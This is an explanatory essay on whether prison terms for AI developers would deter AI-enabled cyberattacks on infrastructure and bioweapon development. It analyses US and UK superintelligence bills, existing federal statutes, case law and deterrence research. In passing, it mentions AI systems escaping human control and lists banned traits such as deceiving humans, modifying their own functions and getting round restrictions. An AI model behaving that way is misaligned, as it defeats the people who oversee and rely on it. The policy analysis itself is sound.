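# Can criminal penalties on AI researchers prevent attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons?

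## The question and the terms it needs

Criminal penalties for developing artificial intelligence (AI) are fines and prison terms for people who build or release AI models that a legislature has banned or restricted. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, people who recklessly breach certain provisions of the act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom have also proposed prison terms. The American sponsors wrote their bill mainly to address AI that escapes human control, but it would also have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists unauthorised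 cyberattacks among those capabilities.

A state, a terrorist group or a gang might also use AI to attack critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, transport and hospitals, whose failure endangers the public) or to make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, in their cyber operations. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is fair to ask whether prison terms for AI researchers would prevent such attacks, but that was not the main purpose of the bills' sponsors.

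### Two questions in one

Anyone who asks whether punishing developers would prevent attacks is asking two things. Does the punishment frighten attackers? And does it change what developers make available to attackers? (A developer is a person or company that builds or releases an AI model; a researcher is an individual who does this work.)

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterward, while deterrence by denial makes the act less attractive by making it unlikely to succeed. According to an Atlantic Council article (2021), punishment in military strategy has often meant threatening an opponent's population and industry, and denial has meant convincing him that he will not reach his goals on the battlefield. Swan's book review, *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, illustrates denial with a parked car. If the car has a camera, an anti-theft device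 and nothing valuable on the seat, a thief expects to gain less and probably tries an easier car. This is an example of displacement, an attacker's switch to another tool, supplier or method when somebody blocks his first choice.

Punishment deters people who expect to suffer it, so a penalty on AI developers can hardly deter attackers. Suppose a gang plans to shut down a hospital's computers using a commercial AI model, and the legislature then passes a 20-year sentence for the people who trained the model. The gang's members still run the same chance of arrest and face the same sentence for the attack, which was already a serious crime.

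There are exceptions, because an attacker is sometimes also a developer. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models, which would include a terrorist group that retrains a downloaded model. But a group planning mass murder already risks the heaviest sentences in law, so another charge is unlikely to deter it. A law on AI work is more likely to deter an employee from leaking a model, since it might be the main thing he has to fear.

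The case for penalties therefore depends almost entirely on what developers make available. Under this kind of rule, which lawyers call gatekeeper liability, the state punishes a party who could have blocked another's wrong, in order to make that party block it. In strategists' terms, the law threatens developers with punishment so that they will deny attackers the use of their models. Denial can make some attackers give up beforehand and others try and fail, but it may achieve nothing if an attacker finds an equivalent model elsewhere.

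### Criminal penalties and states of mind

A criminal penalty follows a prosecution, usually by the state, in which the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. A civil penalty or an award of damages usually follows a claim by a regulator or an injured party, who generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The result is a payment or a court order. A company can be a defendant in either kind of case. It can pay a fine out of revenue, but nobody can serve a prison term in a researcher's place. That is much of why prison appeals to people who suspect that rich companies treat fines as a running cost.

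Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* describes the aim as getting legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, in favour of four defined terms. From the most blameworthy to the least, and applied to the result of a person's conduct, they are:

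- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object. A researcher trains a model so that a group he supports can kill people with it.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A developer sells access to a customer who has shown her his plan to shut down a hospital and his means of doing it; she does not want the attack, but she has no real doubt that it will happen.
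- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A laboratory head reads test results showing that a model gives novices serious help towards a weapon, and releases it without safeguards to keep a launch date.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not, in a gross departure from reasonable care. Another laboratory head releases the same model without running the tests that any competent colleague would have run, and the danger never occurs to him.

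Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a statute that requires a less culpable one. If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a researcher who was only careless could not be convicted. A legislature can set a lower standard, and it can require no mental state (mens rea) at all if it makes that intention plain.

In cases of misuse, prosecutors would mostly have to rely on recklessness. A company with millions of customers is almost never practically certain that one of them will attack a water plant, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge, let alone purpose. Recklessness requires less, but the evidence for it can be ambiguous. A developer who says that tests "could not rule out" that a model would help novices may have noticed a substantial risk, or may only have been honest about the limits of testing. Under the Code's definition,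 a court would have to consider how large the risk was, what the developer knew about it, and whether there was a good enough reason to take it.

The same distinction appears in proposals that protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

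### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person or a state deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. Loss of control means that the model acts against its operators' wishes. Bengio and colleagues use the second term more narrowly, for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The two dangers can overlap, because somebody might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control.

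A prison term for AI researchers that makes good sense against loss of control can be a weak way to prevent misuse. If a researcher builds a system that escapes control, the penalty applies to the person whose act created the danger. In a case of misuse, someone else has to decide to attack, and that person may live in another country, may never have dealt with the developer, and may have several models to choose from.

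### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's options for dealing with misuse after release depend on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests through an application or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for signs of misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run the model and alter it.

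Bengio and colleagues describe several grades of access between a fully private model and one with public weights, data and code. One of the hosted grades lets customers retrain a model for their own needs without holding its weights. The download matters most for misuse, because afterwards the developer cannot recall the copies or oblige anyone to install a correction. Users can remove the safeguards, and an attacker can work offline, unmonitored. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated attacker can still look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

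Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as open release, except that the thief chooses who gets the model and has none of a company's legal or commercial reasons for restraint. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

A threat of prison can influence an open-weight release only before it happens, but it can influence the developer of a hosted model for as long as the service runs, because the developer continues to decide whom to serve and what to refuse.

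### Who the attackers are

Security researchers usually rank attackers by capacity. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a study its head wrote with the research organisation RAND, describes a range from opportunistic criminals who want money to nation-state operations with very large resources. Such a ranking helps engineers decide how strong a defence to build. Deterrence also depends on motive, so the table shows both capacity and motive. Its entries are typical cases, and real groups often fit more than one.

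| Attacker | What it wants | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Intelligence, leverage, the means to disable an enemy's services in a conflict | Very little, except freedom from retaliation if others identify it |
| Group acting for a state | Its sponsor's aims, at a distance that lets the sponsor deny them; sometimes profit | The sponsor's full resources and a free choice of targets |
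| Terrorist group | Fear, publicity, deaths, political change | Specialists, laboratories, and time out of sight of the police |
| Criminal gang | Money, through theft or ransom | Rare skills, which it may be able to buy, and any reason for destruction that does not pay |
| Lone individual | Revenge, notoriety or a cause | Money, colleagues, equipment and often expertise |
| Insider (an employee or contractor of a developer or of the target) | Money, revenge, or service to a cause or another state | Anonymity, and often the means to carry out an attack alone |

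AI makes the most difference where it supplies something in the last column. This difference is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Someone working alone may get a great deal of advice from a model and still lack equipment, regulated materials and practice in difficult procedures. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite regard these gaps as serious remaining barriers to making a biological weapon.

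Researchers also disagree about whether harmful capabilities mainly make skilled attackers more efficient or mainly let novices attempt what they could not attempt before. Much of the case for penalties depends on the answer, because withholding a model would deprive novices of something they would find hard to replace, while skilled people with an organisation behind them are the most likely to have another way of getting what they need.

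Insiders are hard to place on any scale of capacity because their advantage is the access they already have. They may not even have to take a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on protecting the ideas behind AI models, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some of these ideas.

### From law to harm

*Misuse Chain* is the name that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) gives to the stages at which society can step in against a harmful use of AI. The paper's argument is that measures aimed at capabilities become easier to justify as the possible harm grows, as the other stages become harder to defend, and as better techniques allow the measures to hit their target more narrowly. Penalties on developers start further back, with a statute, and a reduction in harm has to come through six links:

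1. Law. A statute forbids something and threatens a penalty, which achieves nothing if the developer is out of its reach or if nobody enforces it.
2. Developer's choice. The developer is supposed to respond by building or releasing something safer, but may instead ignore the threat, hide the work or move it abroad.
3. Available capability. One developer's caution leaves the world's stock of dangerous capability much as it was if a comparable model is already open for download.
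4. Attacker's access. An attacker whom one supplier turns away may steal a model or buy from the underground markets that, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, now sell ready-made AI tools for attacks.
5. Attack. Loss of access prevents no attack if the attacker can manage without AI, or would have failed for some other reason anyway.
6. Harm. Fewer attacks need not mean much less harm, because the attackers who give up may be the weakest ones, who would have done the least damage.

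An advocate of penalties needs some evidence for every link. Moderate losses at each link add up quickly, and we can calculate exactly how much with a formula for the number of attacks prevented. The third link is the hardest to judge. Bengio and colleagues describe one approach, which is to estimate marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. A single release may look harmless by that measure, but they warn that small increases from successive releases can accumulate into a large one, so the existence of a similar model is a weaker excuse for releasing a new one than it seems.

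Restrictions on capability that hinder misuse tend to hinder legitimate use as well. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The overlap is close in computer security, where people who repair software and people who attack it both begin by looking for its weaknesses. A developer who withholds a model for fear of prison also withholds it from the people defending hospitals and power grids, and the attacks that succeed as a result must be weighed against the ones the law prevents.

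## Which crimes an AI researcher could be charged with

No American or British law in force makes it a crime simply to train a powerful general-purpose AI model. If a stranger uses a researcher's model in an attack, prosecutors have to charge the researcher under older laws about weapons, terrorism and hacking. Under nearly all of these, they must prove that she knew or intended what the attacker would do. The bills in Congress and Parliament would avoid that difficulty by making it a crime to build or release the model.

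### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, aims to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September 2026. Misuse was a lesser concern for the sponsors, but Casar did warn of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" in a statement that appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

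Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that somebody could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A good chatbot arguably already matches people at a broad range of tasks, so it could have met the earlier definition.

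The part of the bill most relevant to misuse is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Del Schlangen's critical article in Reason in November 2026, the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A model could therefore be illegal because it would help someone design a weapon or break into a water company's network, even if nobody expects it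 to escape control.

Schlangen objects that the ban would cover models already in use. He points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Whether the ban covers these models would depend largely on how a court read the word "display". A hosted model that refuses every request for help with a weapon might not display the trait, even though its weights contain the knowledge. This would be harder to argue for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

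Under the bill, only some researchers seem to risk prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that certain company decision-makers, and individuals unaffiliated with a company, could face up to 20 years if they recklessly violate the law. If so, a junior researcher who follows instructions at a large company is at less risk than someone who trains the same model independently. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

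For most crimes, recklessness means disregarding a risk of harm. Under this bill, it would presumably mean disregarding the risk that the model falls within the ban. A test report showing that the model gives novices real help towards a weapon would be strong evidence, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that an attack had happened or that anyone had planned one.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which deployment would require federal approval. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the threshold for the pause is 10^25 computing operations in training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A researcher whose training run was large enough could violate the pause even if the model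 had no dangerous capabilities.

Sanders and Casar say that their bill's 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It matches the maximum under 18 U.S.C. 832, but that statute applies only to people who wilfully take part in, or knowingly support, the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power". Breaking the general ban on making atomic weapons in 42 U.S.C. 2122 carries a sentence of 25 years to life under 42 U.S.C. 2272, so the bill's maximum is lower than the minimum for that crime. The bill is stricter in that it requires only recklessness, while both nuclear offences require knowledge or wilfulness.

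The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reported in November that S. 5493 and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027, and President Trump, who has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, could veto it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a bill might leave out the traits concerning weapons and hacking, which would make it much less relevant to misuse.

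### The British draft

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British counterpart. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents both countries' bills as a response to fears of AI escaping human control. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a parliamentarian who supported the British bill and mentioned infrastructure, but he feared an AI system "capable of seizing control" of it without anyone directing the system to do so. ControlAI's draft predates the version that went before Parliament in September 2026, and the two may differ in detail.

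ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security, through its capacity to overcome or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would be an offence to develop such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. It would also be an offence to "facilitate" its development, and the draft counts as facilitation any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill". There are four of these skills:

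- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other resources
- developing high-risk technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order that model weights be forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

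The draft law's list includes both cyberattack and biological weapons, but the AI system must have the skill "independently". This means that any human involvement is nominal, or limited to providing resources or access or carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise too slight to count as real control. A novice in a laboratory who simply does what the model tells him fits that description, but an experienced hacker who chooses the target, plans the operation and uses a model to write some of the code does not. The draft would therefore cover help that turns a novice into a threat better than help that makes a skilled attacker faster. Its purpose is to protect human control, and a system that needs a competent human in charge is little threat to that.

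The draft defines recklessness more broadly than the American test does. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and she either went ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted differently. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore be convicted, though under the *Model Penal Code* that would be negligence. The draft also presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. It requires courts to consider whether the person ignored warnings or test results.

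Junior staff face more legal risk than under the American bill. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it too. To use the defence, an individual must show that she did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Good intentions are not a defence to a charge of intentional development. A researcher who trains a model to break into hospital networks might satisfy every element of the crime, even if she does it so that hospitals can repair them.

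ControlAI's draft provides for immunity for whistle-blowers and a scheme under which people can report accidental results without fear of being charged. It does not criminalise work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, even if someone later uses the model against a British power station. The draft also contains errors that a defence lawyer could exploit. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring mandatory precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which covers a minister's duty to review an assessment.

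### Earlier American proposals

Proposals to imprison AI developers predate these bills. In 2024 Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, published an action plan recommending that Congress make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power without permission. Gladstone also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison as a penalty. It was concerned about "weaponization" as well as loss of control, so its plan came closer than the 2026 bills to treating misuse as a main reason for punishment.

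Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of January 2025 was narrower. It would have banned the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China, and wilful violations would have been export-control crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress enacted neither proposal.

### What prosecutors can charge today

Several federal crimes already cover people who help others to carry out attacks. The table gives the main ones, with the longest prison terms.

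| Law | What it forbids | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends such a crime | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge | Life |
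| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Giving property, services, training or expert advice for one of a list of terrorism-related crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support is for such a crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a protected computer | Knowing transmission, with intent to cause damage | Usually 10 years; life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death |
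| 18 U.S.C. 2 | Aiding, abetting or inducing another person's federal crime | Intent to help the crime succeed | The same as for the crime itself |

The acts in the middle column are broad enough to include a good deal of AI work. Section 2339A covers intangible property as well as services, so a set of model weights would probably qualify as material support. But the requirements in the third column limit these laws, so none of them punishes a person who recklessly supplied a tool that someone else used in an attack.

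A related law, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, forbids support to a foreign terrorist organisation that the government has designated. It is somewhat easier to break because the supplier need not know of any planned attack, only that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism. A developer who knowingly gave such a group a customised model could face 20 years in prison even if she believed the group would use it for translation.

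In British hacking cases, prosecutors could also use section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit or assist a computer crime. The maximum sentence is two years. Belief in likely use is a lower standard than knowledge of a plan, and almost any developer of a capable coding model must suspect that some customers will misuse it. However, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool was made for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels and whether it has many legitimate users. All three factors favour the developer of a general-purpose model.

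### Why ignorance of a user's plan usually defeats a charge

To convict someone as an accomplice, an American prosecutor generally has to show that the person wanted the crime to succeed, or at least took part with full knowledge of what it was. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal where someone fired a gun, the Supreme Court held that an accomplice to armed drug dealing must have known about the gun early enough to walk away. A researcher who had never heard of the attacker would have had no chance to walk away from the attack.

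Courts have been reluctant to hold a company responsible just because it knows that some of its many users are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies that had known the group was using their services. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had treated the group's members like any other users and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The case was civil, but the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, and prosecutors in a criminal trial would also have to meet a higher standard of proof.

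If a researcher believes that a customer is very probably planning an attack, and deliberately avoids opening his messages so that she can deny knowing, a court can treat her as if she knew. The Supreme Court set out these two requirements, belief and deliberate avoidance, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, and said that recklessness and negligence don't meet them. A court therefore could not treat a developer as knowing about an attack merely because she failed to set up good monitoring.

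Knowledge is easier to prove against the developer of a hosted model, because the company may have a record of what the user asked and what the model answered. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University the year before. The inquiry may not lead to a charge. If it does, prosecutors could still have trouble proving knowledge. A company's guilty knowledge normally comes from its employees, and if no employee read the conversations before the shooting, it is not clear that anybody at the company knew anything. A court would have to decide whether an automatic reply, or an automatic warning that nobody looked at, can count as the company's knowledge.

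Homicide law is the main exception to the rule that a defendant must have known the plan. In most American states, a person who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter. Causation is usually the obstacle, because courts tend to hold that a killer's free and deliberate choice breaks the causal link between the death and whoever made it possible. But Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, after their son killed four fellow pupils with a gun his father had bought for him. The state's Court of Appeals had allowed the trials because the parents, who lived with their son and had seen warning signs on the day of the shooting, had specific reasons to foresee what he would do. A developer whose model thousands of strangers use is much further removed from the crime, but the case would be closer to the Crumbleys' if employees had read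 and discussed a customer's violent messages.

### Laws that rely on fines, and a proposed shield

The AI safety laws that legislatures have passed mostly regulate company procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 also relies on civil penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. All of these laws penalize the company, and none sends researchers to prison for breaching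 a safety duty.

Italy may go further. Article 24 of its Law 132/2025 instructs the government to create an offence of failing to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems, where the failure puts life, public safety or state security in concrete danger. The offence would cover negligence as well as intent, but prosecutors cannot charge anyone with it until the government issues a decree defining it. It would target poor safeguards rather than the model's capability. ControlAI's draft also makes it an offence to neglect mandatory precautions, but those precautions are meant to stop a model from improving at the precursor skills, and the penalty is a fine.

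In February 2025, the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence is comparatively simple to prove because a tool built for that purpose has no legitimate users. An equivalent ban is much harder to draft for a model that can help people either attack or defend a power grid.

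Illinois SB 3444, which has not become law, would instead shield developers from liability if they publish safety documents. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by making an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing.

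The bill's shield applies only to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". If a human gang used a model to shut down a power grid, the harm would not seem to fit this definition, so the bill would not protect the developer. The shield also excludes reckless harm, so it would rarely matter in a prosecution for a serious crime. As a state law, the bill could not block a federal charge.

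### One release under all these laws

Suppose a researcher runs an open-weight project at a company in California. A colleague tells her in a memo that, in tests, the model gave novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon and was good at finding weaknesses in water utilities' software. She thinks the model is less capable than the tests suggest and has a deadline, so she releases the weights. Eight months later, a man she has never met uses a copy to plan and carry out a computer attack on a water utility, and several people die.

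She is probably not guilty of any of the federal crimes in the table. She sent no commands to the utility and did not intend to damage it. She gave the attacker something useful, but she did not know that he existed, so a charge of material support or of aiding and abetting would fail. She is probably not guilty under section 842(p) either, because she neither intended an attack nor knew of anyone who did. A state prosecutor might charge her with manslaughter. The memo is good evidence that she was aware of a risk, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a stranger's deliberate attack eight months later did not break the chain of causation.

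The result would be much the same if the attack were biological. Section 175 applies to someone who knowingly develops a biological agent as a weapon or knowingly helps a state or organisation do so, and she did neither.

Her company could be in more legal trouble than she is. If it had promised in its safety framework to withhold any model with such test results, California could seek to penalize it under SB 53 for breaking that promise. If it had made no such promise and had published everything the law requires, it might face no penalty under the law. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which could help the colleague who wrote the memo.

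Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, her guilt would not depend on the attack. Her crime would be complete on the day of the release, or earlier, because the bill also forbids developing and possessing a model with a listed trait. The memo would help to prove recklessness, though perhaps nobody would have read it without the attack. Her best arguments would be that she was not one of the decision-makers the bill covers, or that she honestly believed the tests were wrong.

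ControlAI's draft would not apply to the researcher if all the work took place in California. If she had done a substantial part of it in London, a prosecutor could argue that she facilitated the development of superintelligence by improving the model's skill at cyberattack or weapons design. The prosecutor would first have to show that the model had that skill independently. The attack would be weak evidence of this because the attacker planned the operation himself. The test with novices might be better evidence. Her failure to act on the memo would count against her.

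She would be guilty under existing law if the man had written to her before the attack, explained what he meant to do to the utility and asked for help adapting the model, and she had given it. She could then be charged with aiding the attack and with material support, and could face life in prison. Existing law already provides severe penalties for researchers who knowingly help an attacker. The new bills would mainly add a punishment for researchers who are careless about attackers they have never met. Whether that threat would make them more careful is a separate question.

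### Free-speech limits on punishing publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits Congress's power to restrict publication, even of dangerous material. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Instructions are easier to punish when the speaker intends to help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 that a ban on distributing bomb-making information would have to require intent or knowledge to survive in court, and Congress included such a requirement in section 842(p) two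 years later.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which the government stopped a publication about weapons. A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had put together largely from public sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to communicate certain nuclear information with "reason to believe" it will injure the United States, and a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction. Six months later a newspaper published much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran its article. The case is weak authority because no appeals court ruled on the injunction, but it suggests that a judge may accept a restraint on technical information if he thinks the possible harm is great enough.

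AI developers are more likely to cite *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code was a form of expression because programmers read it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication). The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the larger panel never decided it.

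This reasoning fits model weights badly, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what their author thinks. The *Bernstein* panel itself said it was not treating all software as expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for copying DVDs, another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does, so long as the restriction was not aimed at its ideas. Under that approach, a ban on releasing weights that substantially help someone make a biological weapon might well survive. A researcher's paper on how she trained the model, or her published criticism of the ban, would have much stronger protection. The bills' wording creates another constitutional problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids.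 A researcher could fairly argue that she cannot know whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

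## How the threat of prison changes what developers do

A prison term makes AI developers more careful only if they think they might have to serve it. Economists usually begin with a rule from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared in 1968. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. In its simplest form, the rule says that he offends when:

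gain from the offence > chance of punishment × severity of punishment

If the head of a laboratory thinks an unlawful release carries a 2% chance of a ten-year sentence, her expected punishment is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A legislature could double it by raising the sentence to 20 years or by hiring enough investigators to raise the chance to 4%, and by this measure the two reforms are equivalent.

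Offenders do not seem to give equal weight to the chance of conviction and the severity of the punishment. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more. One likely reason is that a person who does not expect to be caught has little reason to care about the sentence.

### Certainty and severity

Later research mostly supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that what deters people is the certainty of being caught, much more than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing:

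- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.
- In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, young people did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and came under the adult courts.
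- In a national survey, young men thought they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they reached the age of majority, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

Nagin infers that going from no prison to a short term can matter a good deal, while adding years to an already long sentence deters few people or none. If that is true of AI developers, it hardly matters whether the maximum is 20 years, as in the American bill, or life, as in ControlAI's British draft. A six-month sentence that was likely to be imposed might deter more people than either.

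In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful jobs, but much less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The finding about jobs is encouraging for advocates of penalties, because few people have better lawful job options than AI researchers.

These studies are mainly about street crime. A company director has more time to think than a teenager stealing a car, and she has lawyers to advise her and a career to lose. But these differences probably make the certainty of being caught even more important. Nagin points out that an arrest alone can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, and that this harm may far exceed the legal punishment. A well-known researcher could lose most of what she values when she is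 arrested, whatever sentence she later receives.

A developer's chance of being caught depends on the offence. A training run above a legal threshold of computing power uses many chips and a lot of electricity, and usually a large staff knows about it, so an agency has several ways to discover it. Recklessness about what a model can do may leave no trace except a few internal messages. Unless there is an attack, prosecutors will probably learn of it only from an inspector or a colleague.

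### From offender to gatekeeper

Becker's rule describes someone deciding whether to commit a crime for his own benefit. A developer whose model a stranger misuses is a gatekeeper instead, in a position that Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed for professions such as accountancy and law. A gatekeeper decides how much to spend on precautions, so the rule becomes that he takes a precaution when:

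cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of punishment × severity of punishment

Suppose better monitoring of customers would cost a developer $5 million and cut its chance of a penalty from 3% to 1%. If the penalty is a $100 million fine, monitoring saves $2 million in expected fines, so a company that cares only about money would not pay for it. If the fine is $500 million, monitoring saves $10 million in expected fines, and the company would pay for it.

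A developer acting as a gatekeeper is easier to deter than an attacker in one respect. It gets no share of a ransom and isn't attacking for a cause, so the penalty only has to outweigh the cost of taking care and the sales lost by refusing dangerous customers. Even a modest penalty might be enough to get a developer to take a small precaution.

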